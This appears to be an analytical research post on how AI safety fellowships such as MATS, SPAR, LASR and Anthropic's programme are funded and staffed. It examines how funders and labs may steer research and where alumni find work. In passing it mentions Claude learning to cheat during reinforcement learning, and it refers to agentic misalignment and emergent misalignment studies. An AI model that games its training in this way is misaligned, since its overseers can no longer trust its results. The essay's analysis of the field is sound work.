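The other program's cost per fellow is three times Kidd's $40,800, but Kidd was giving the cost of adding one more person to an existing program. Dividing MATS's 2025 cash by the 175 fellows in its winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 cohorts gives about $119,000 each. That figure is also imperfect, because MATS received some of the money for later cohorts and spends a lot on extensions. Still, the two programs may not differ much in overall cost per fellow.

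MATS could end if its funder doesn't renew a grant, while Anthropic's fellowship could end if executives stop thinking it is worth the money. A philanthropist might stop funding good research because other causes look better, whereas a company might stop because the research no longer helps it. This gives mentors in the company's fellowship a more direct reason to pick useful topics.

### How a funder can steer

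Funders influence research most openly through calls for proposals. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team asked for proposals on several research directions it considered priorities. According to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), this helped raise its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Applicants therefore have a reason to choose questions that fit those priorities.

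Coefficient funds the fellowships mostly from a different part of its budget, which it calls capacity building. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, this part funds projects that bring new people into work on the risks of advanced AI, support people already doing it, or contribute to public discussion. A mentorship program can meet these aims whether its fellows study neural networks or treaties. The list of technical priorities may still influence fellows' work indirectly, since a mentor at a nonprofit might win a technical grant and then offer fellows part of the same project.

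Funders can also attach a purpose to a grant. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* records $2,321,550 in March 2025 for extensions of projects from MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort. The funder could have reviewed the projects by then and paid only for those it liked, but the stated purpose covers the cohort's extensions in general. The grants to LASR, Arcadia Impact and Kairos also specify activities but not research topics. The Cooperative AI Foundation's $68,294 gift to MATS may be an exception, because the foundation is named after a research subject, but MATS doesn't say what the gift was for.

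General support gives the grantee even more freedom. Under the two-year grant, Coefficient pays MATS without specifying which topics to cover, and the chain of trust determines what fellows study. At least 59% of what Coefficient and Good Ventures gave MATS in 2025 seems to have been general support. This is fairly good evidence that the funder doesn't use its grants to MATS to buy particular research.

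But general support runs out. The grantmaker's announcements mention support for MATS in November 2023, May 2024, December 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, so MATS faced at least five funding decisions in 18 months. The two-year grant gives it more time before the next one, but a refusal when that grant ends, probably in 2027, would be much more damaging than one in 2023. Staff who know this might avoid mentors they expect the funder to dislike, without anyone at Coefficient asking them to. There is no public evidence that this has happened at MATS, though such caution would leave hardly any.

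Kairos provides the clearest evidence of steering by funders. It thanked Coefficient for "substantially shaping" its strategy. That may be a little generous, as public thanks to funders tend to be, but Kairos also lists the greater availability of funding among its reasons for changing direction in February 2026, when it decided to grow quickly and start several new kinds of program. Two months later, it argued that the field lacked generalists, who run organizations and projects, more than it lacked researchers. MATS has since started a track for founders and people who build up the field.

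All of this affects how many people do research and how many do other things, but it doesn't determine which question a SPAR mentor proposes. Coefficient may have much more influence over the field's size and composition than over the content of a given paper. Someone who looked only at papers could easily miss that influence.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warns in his letter against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees "almost like subcontractors." He praises funding any opportunity that does enough good for its cost, because this leaves room for grantees who know their work better than the funder does. He also says Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

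The same letter says Coefficient needs to become more ambitious, and praises staff who take responsibility for a whole problem and help create new organizations to work on it. Berger admits that these aims are in tension. A funder that recruits a founder and designs the job makes many of the choices a grantee would otherwise make.

### Ties between funders and labs

Some of the people involved have close personal or professional ties. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired him. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy awarded MATS its largest grant about three months after that report, so his former colleagues made the decision, and nothing suggests that he took part.

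Berger's wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, as he discloses in a footnote to his letter. Her job can't explain the May 2025 grant, or the $250,000 that Coefficient says it gave in 2019 to the student project that became MATS. It does matter for the next renewal, and Coefficient would do well to say who will make that decision. Kidd also mentions that former MATS staff now manage Anthropic's outside partnerships on AI safety.

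Such overlaps are common in the field. While mapping it, the blogger deathisbad noticed the same names at several organizations and learned from Kidd that these were often funders who had taken advisory or leadership roles at groups they supported. Deathisbad didn't think this was improper. Still, an advisory role can give a donor influence that doesn't appear in the terms of a grant.

Evidence about the donors' investments is weaker. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* says that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. This needs better confirmation, especially since the same site's entry on the MATS grant failed a source check. If this is true, the fellowships' main donors have had a large financial interest in a lab whose employees mentor fellows. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder supported AI safety work, also invested $500 million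 in Anthropic. That stake has since been sold, and Fortune reports that the $884 million in proceeds went toward repaying FTX's customers.

Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees could soon matter more than any of these ties. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Before Anthropic's IPO, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion. The company then went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the pledges at $112 billion, 16 times the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has directed since 2014.

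Employees of AI companies also have money to give. About half of Anthropic's employees are in a program that matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company is also putting 5% of its shares, valued at about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund that might make large donations to nonprofits. OpenAI let staff donate shares in 2021 and 2022 and opened another donation round in November 2025 after a delay of about 18 months, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

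Much of this money may pass through Coefficient Giving, which already funds the fellowships. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor calls it "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new giving.

The Next Web (TNW) argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If Anthropic's shares fell by half, donors who hold them would have half as much to give, perhaps just when the company was under pressure and most needed outside scrutiny. The growth in the co-founders' pledges shows that this effect can be very large. Programs hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff could also become reluctant to criticize the company, even before any money arrived.

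Berger has addressed only part of this in his published replies. He told Semafor that the new giving, which he estimates at $40 billion a year, would be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy. That is true of charity as a whole, but AI safety is a small field where a few donors can dominate. He also said of companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves," which suggests he sees a need for outside scrutiny. Coefficient's effort to bring in more donors could reduce its dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but the money wouldn't be more independent of the labs if most of the new donors worked at Anthropic.

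None of these ties shows that a lab has influenced what fellows study. Evidence of influence might be a grant refused because a mentor had criticized Anthropic, a grant with conditions about topics, or a program that dropped a subject after a donor complained. There seems to be no public record of such a case at MATS, LASR or SPAR. The timing also makes influence less likely, since many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, long after fellows finished most of the work covered here. But the ties do weaken one argument for the view that fellowships widen the group of people who set the agenda, because a fellowship with no lab employees could still depend on people who became rich by building a lab.

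### What fellows can afford to study

Computing power, at $15,000 a month, makes up almost half of the estimated cost of an Anthropic fellow. If a high-end chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that pays for about eight chips running day and night. This is enough to fine-tune open models of moderate size, as Li and colleagues did with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, and to repeat an experiment with different data.

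Testing finished models can be cheaper. Petri's launch tests used 7,770 conversations across 14 target models. At a dollar per conversation, they would cost about half of one fellow's monthly allowance, plus the cost of the judge models. A fellow can therefore try a good idea for a test on every major company's products without asking the companies for permission.

MATS's computing allowance for January 2027 is slightly higher, at up to $16,000 a month. Over twelve weeks it could reach about $44,000, more than the $40,800 Kidd gave as the total cost of an additional fellow in 2026. Either MATS now offers much more computing power, or it expects most fellows to spend far less than the limit. SPAR has so far tried to keep computing costs low. Kairos now says SPAR should stop doing so, a change that could let part-time fellows run larger experiments.

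Free products from the labs probably have little effect on which topics fellows choose. OpenAI's $120,000 gift comes to $1,000 for each of the 120 fellows MATS planned for summer 2026, and Codex mainly helps them write code faster. A much larger gift might tempt fellows to study whichever company's models were free.

These budgets are too small to train a frontier model from scratch. They also make it hard to study problems that appear only after long reinforcement learning on a very capable model, such as those Anthropic found when Claude learned to cheat.

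Relying on public access to models also limits what fellows can study. A fellow using an ordinary API can read a model's answers but can't record its activations, so most interpretability research has to use open models. A company can also retire a model before anyone repeats an experiment on it. A larger grant could pay for longer training runs on Llama or Qwen, but it couldn't buy Claude's weights or the records of how Anthropic trained it.

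## Where fellows work afterwards

A fellow who wants to work with Claude's weights or training records needs a job at Anthropic. Others want a lab job for the pay, or because they think the labs' safety teams do the most important work. If fellows choose projects to help them get these jobs, employers influence the research without proposing or funding it.

### Placement rates

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni do. Anthropic says it has hired over 35% of its fellows.

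These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the programs. Anthropic's rate counts only fellows hired by Anthropic, while a rate like MATS's also counts those who go to other employers, such as Redwood Research. If the 35% applies to all 200-plus fellows, Anthropic has hired at least 70 of them. LASR takes so few people that a handful of career changes would move its rate by several points.

The share of MATS graduates working in the field has slipped to 75%. MATS's call for autumn 2026 gave the earlier figure, 80% of those who graduated before 2025. If about 450 people had graduated by the end of 2025, 175 of them that year, then 75% is about 338 people. Earlier graduates would account for 220 of them (80% of 275), leaving 118 of the 2025 graduates, or 67%. This assumes that none of the earlier graduates have since left the field, and recent graduates may need more time to enter it. Five months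 after the spring 2024 extension, 61% of fellows worked full-time on safety and another 22% did some safety-related work, according to MATS.

"Works in AI safety" also covers very different careers. If 75 of 100 alumni work in the field, 10 or 60 of them might be at frontier labs. The published rate would be 75% either way, but in the second case most of the alumni it counts would work for the companies whose influence is in question.

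*Apply to MATS 9.0* gives a longer list of employers, counting "200+" alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), Apollo "and more." By the rough estimate above, about 220 alumni were in the field altogether, so this count includes nearly all of them and gives almost no information about the share at the labs.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, but the results don't give a usable estimate of the share working at frontier labs. The 123 alumni who chose to respond were probably more engaged and successful than the rest, and the results table covers 106 of them. Weighted by cohort size, the table puts about 95% at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs. Those categories could overlap, but the accompanying commentary gives a range of roughly 50% to 80% or more for safety organizations. The table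 also puts all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 cohort's extension at frontier labs, when they could hardly have left MATS yet, so it probably contains a coding error.

### A study of more than 600 alumni

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay analyzed 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart Labs, IAPS and PIBBSS. Several of these programs train people mainly for policy or journalism, and he did not include SPAR, LASR or Anthropic's fellowship.

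Clay's firmest results are about people who did more than one fellowship. The table shows the five programs with the most profiles:

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

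Overall, 21.5% of fellows had done at least one other fellowship. MATS tends to come last, while ERA more often leads to another program. Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a technical training program. These moves give some support to the idea that fellows circulate within a network of programs, but nearly four in five did only one fellowship.

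Clay also estimated how many alumni stayed in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data and decided who counted by his own judgment, without a formal definition. He calls the results directional.

A reader then asked Clay a question he had left open, about what proportion of alumni work for frontier labs, at which labs, and in which roles. Clay estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people, but he excluded anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team, so the estimate covers only alumni who do other work at labs. He lists which fellowships' alumni go to which labs among the questions his dataset could still answer.

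MATS has separately put the ratio of alumni working on AI safety to alumni working on capabilities (making AI more powerful) at eight to one. If 75% work on safety, about 9% would work on capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 4.5% figure, because people can work on capabilities outside the frontier labs, and MATS trains more engineers than the policy programs do.

### The researchers employers want

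To learn what kinds of people employers need, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 senior people in the field in early 2024 and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors develop new directions by joining theory to experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each one to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough about research to be useful but are at their best managing people and projects. The examples of Connectors included Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris, and the examples of Iterators included Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda.

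| Employer or setting in 2024 | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs' safety teams | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs wanted people who could clear their backlog of experiments. Small organizations had little use for another Connector, because most existed to pursue the ideas of the Connector who founded them. Some growing organizations thought people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, and preferred to hire someone who would cooperate with current leadership.

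Funders of independent researchers also wanted more proposals on a few established directions, such as Open Philanthropy's stated priorities and the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. Independent researchers have no employer, but they depend on grants, so these preferences limit what they can study. A third of fellows from the spring 2024 extension were doing independent research five months later.

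A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the emphasis on Iterators. The team's most important opening was for a manager, and it also badly needed research engineers. But the manager had to be enthusiastic about the team's research agenda, so the team was not really seeking new directions.

Another reader compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This is a good objection, because existing organizations hire people to carry out their current agendas, and the interviews couldn't include organizations that hadn't been founded yet. yams and colleagues had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations. Their interviews show what employers wanted, which may be a poor guide to what the field lacked.

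In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators for established agendas. Most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. MATS itself thought that training people to set agendas might do more good than training more people to follow them.

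That forecast deserves some caution because Teichman was summarizing impressions, MATS chose the organizations, and nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 findings still applied. The 2024 interviewees also disagreed about future needs. For now, employers and funders have told MATS they mainly want work on existing agendas.

### How a job can change a project

Fellows want to work at labs. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows which employers should come to a career fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. MATS pointed out that 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, subjects in which labs have leading teams. The fellows' research subjects might therefore explain their preferred employers. But a commenter suggested that people may also have taken up interpretability because labs were hiring for it, and the survey doesn't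 show how much each explanation contributes.

The way employers hire gives a better idea of the incentives. Teichman's interviewees cared most about having worked with a candidate, or having a strong reference from someone they trusted, and less about publications. They needed to avoid bad hires because they had too few senior staff to supervise new people. A fellow who wants a job therefore has most reason to impress their mentor, which usually means doing well on a question the mentor cares about.

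A fellow whose mentor works at a lab can please the mentor and a potential employer with much the same work. MATS told applicants to the summer 2026 megastream that its fellows often end up at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI. Wanting to please a mentor at MIRI or a university could draw a fellow away from the labs' questions.

Fellows also have a career reason to avoid work without visible results. One MATS mentor observed that projects whose results others can easily assess help fellows' careers most, even if mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking. The mentor had begun choosing people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program. In the 2025 survey, 30 alumni said MATS had helped them by strengthening their résumé and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference, compared with 32 who mentioned better research or technical skills.

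These pressures probably affect the type of research more than the topic. A fellow can show experimental skill by finding a flaw in a lab's favorite method, as Nanda's fellows did with sparse autoencoders. A fellow who has a half-finished theory of agency after twelve weeks will find it much harder to show a hiring manager its value. The labs' demand for Iterators can therefore crowd out theory while leaving fellows fairly free to reach unwelcome empirical results.

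The clearest effect was on whom MATS admits. After the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues concluded that MATS should favor Iterators because they were easier to identify, train and place. They also wanted MATS to keep room for Connectors, treat them as if they were in a residency, and not judge them by short-term output. Ryan Kidd later wrote that MATS was placing people mostly as Iterators, and that the share of strong Connectors seemed to have fallen, though their number had generally risen as the program grew.

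Employers told MATS what they wanted, and MATS adjusted its selection to match. This is stronger evidence of steering than any guess about fellows' motives, although labs were only some of the employers MATS consulted.

### Lab jobs or new organizations?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field gives too little status to people who start organizations or train others. He says research jobs tend to offer better pay, status and access to offices and advisors, so capable people have little reason to found anything. Grantmakers have also sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new groups. Kidd, who has a stake in this as a founder, admits he has less evidence for some of these claims than he would like.

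Kidd's main argument is that the field is growing too slowly. Applications to mentor at MATS were rising by 50% a year, but the number of researchers working in the field was rising by only 25%. At that rate, the field would be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd would like it to be 10 to 100 times as large by then, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. He thinks that hiring one person at a time won't be enough, and that the field needs founders who can create places for many others.

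Kidd answers three objections. He tells people who think the main shortage is good ideas that AI control, oversight, interpretability and several other agendas could absorb many more researchers, and that the field could also run contests for new ideas. He thinks programs and funders can keep standards high if growth attracts weaker applicants. Some founders would succeed without help, but he notes that the startup incubator Y Combinator has still produced some great companies.

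A critic who had evaluated grants agreed that more people should found organizations but found the arguments weak. If the aim were just to expand the field, Anthropic and DeepMind could hire huge numbers of people, which the critic thought would mostly do harm. The critic argued that good founders need their own understanding of the problem, because a safety nonprofit has no customers to tell it when it is going wrong. The critic expected that young founders without this understanding would often end up selling training tasks to big labs. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such companies to come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted it. The critic expected many more, since the business had only recently become very profitable.

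They also disagreed about how well the programs select fellows. The critic argued that rejected applicants will learn to imitate whatever the programs look for, so selection becomes less reliable as the applicant pool grows. Kidd said MATS's standards had risen with every cohort, and noted that its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. But a falling acceptance rate shows only that more people applied for each place, not that MATS picked the right ones. The critic would also expect the rate to fall if more people were trying to get past the selection process.

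The critic also claimed that half of recent fellows could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd thought this was false. Someone who had been a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 said that a few fellows seemed never to have thought about the danger, but most were very concerned. All three were relying on personal impressions.

Another critic accused MATS of replacing almost all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems with people who worked on easier, useless ones. Kidd didn't accept that criticism, but he agreed that MATS's mentors had become more empirical and that many now cared mainly about fellows' ability to carry out research. He considered this an advantage.

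There is a reasonable case for joining a lab first. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a DeepMind employee, argued in 2024 that whoever builds AGI should have an excellent alignment team, that some research needs direct access to frontier models, and that inexperienced founders are likely to fail. A fellow could also learn at a lab and leave later to start an organization, but by then they may have adopted the lab's view of which problems matter.

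The dispute about founders differs somewhat from the dispute about agendas, because a hundred new groups could all work on AI control. Labs already pursue most of the agendas that Kidd thinks could absorb people. A new organization widens the agenda only if it studies a different question or would answer the same question differently.

MATS has started supporting both routes. Its new residency takes up to 30 experienced researchers a year and lasts 6 to 24 months. One track is only for people founding a new agenda or organization, and they can't use it to extend an existing agenda. Another is open to, among others, MATS alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab." For those alumni, at least, MATS seems to regard independent research as temporary work before a lab job.

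### Apollo, Timaeus and the labs

MATS says 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. If that applies to the roughly 450 who graduated before 2026, about 45 people have done so. By comparison, Anthropic seems to have hired at least 70 fellows from its own program in under two years. A founder can influence more research than one new employee, so the larger group doesn't necessarily have more influence.

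MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* includes accounts from two founders. Marius Hobbhahn was a fellow in winter 2022–23 and later started Apollo Research. He says that founders need to know and trust one another, and that MATS let people see each other's research progress without committing to anything. Jesse Hoogland, who now directs Timaeus, describes MATS as the turning point that led him into technical safety research.

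Apollo's agenda overlaps a good deal with the labs'. Apollo tests frontier models for dangerous behavior, as Anthropic, for instance, also does before releasing a model. Apollo is independent mostly in that its researchers don't work for the company that wants to sell the model. But Apollo can study a model before its release only if the developer grants access, so the developer can affect what Apollo studies without having any say in its general mission.

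Timaeus is better evidence of a new agenda. It works on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a model during training, whereas researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to models that have finished training. Timaeus draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many settings can produce the same behavior. While he was a fellow, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop. He then helped organize two conferences that led to the agenda, and there is no sign that a lab asked for it.

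Hubinger mentored both Hobbhahn and Hoogland. He also mentored Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein, who now work at Anthropic. A mentor's agenda evidently doesn't determine fellows' later careers, even if it determines their first project. But MATS selected all four for its website, which is unlikely to feature fellows who left the field or started something that failed.

Many other alumni organizations are businesses. Those MATS has named include Atla AI, Leap Labs and Theorem Labs, where the lead author on Anthropic's agentic misalignment study now works. A business has to study something that customers or investors will pay for. If its best customers are frontier labs, it may depend on those labs more than an academic who has never worked at one does.

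Labs can also adopt new agendas. MATS says its fellows helped develop emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting, among other subjects. Their contribution could have been large or small, but this statement makes it more likely that fellowships played some role in emergent misalignment. Labs now study both subjects themselves, so a count of their current research topics would miss outsiders' contributions to starting this work.

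### If AI can run the experiments

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do safety research, with 28 people. The comparison matters for fellowships because MATS mostly trains Iterators, who run experiments quickly, and AI seems most likely to take over that part of research.

To compare people and AI systems fairly, researchers usually have to give both the same problem and a way to score the answers. The result shows who is better at solving a problem somebody else chose, but not who would have thought of asking a model trained on insecure code about dinner parties. The group of 28 people is also small enough that, if half of them succeeded at a task, the 95% margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way. A newcomer in the first month of a fellowship may also do much worse than an experienced researcher,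 so it matters a lot which of them the AI is compared with.

If AI systems can do a fellow's experiments more cheaply, mentors will have less reason to take on fellows as extra labor. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They had found that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than beginners, who tended to accept bad code that somebody later had to rewrite. A fellow's value would then depend more on judging which experiment to run and whether to believe the result.

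The programs could still be useful. Employers also use them to see how people work over several months, and the field is short of senior researchers who can supervise others. People usually become good supervisors by doing a lot of research themselves. If mentors gave all the routine experiments to AI, they might produce more papers this year but have fewer capable successors in five years.

The effect on agendas could go either way. Labs can use their best systems before anyone else and have far more computing power, so they could pursue their own questions with less outside help. But a Connector with an unusual idea might no longer need to recruit a team of Iterators. They would still have to pay for computing power, and the funders MATS interviewed in 2024 preferred familiar ideas.
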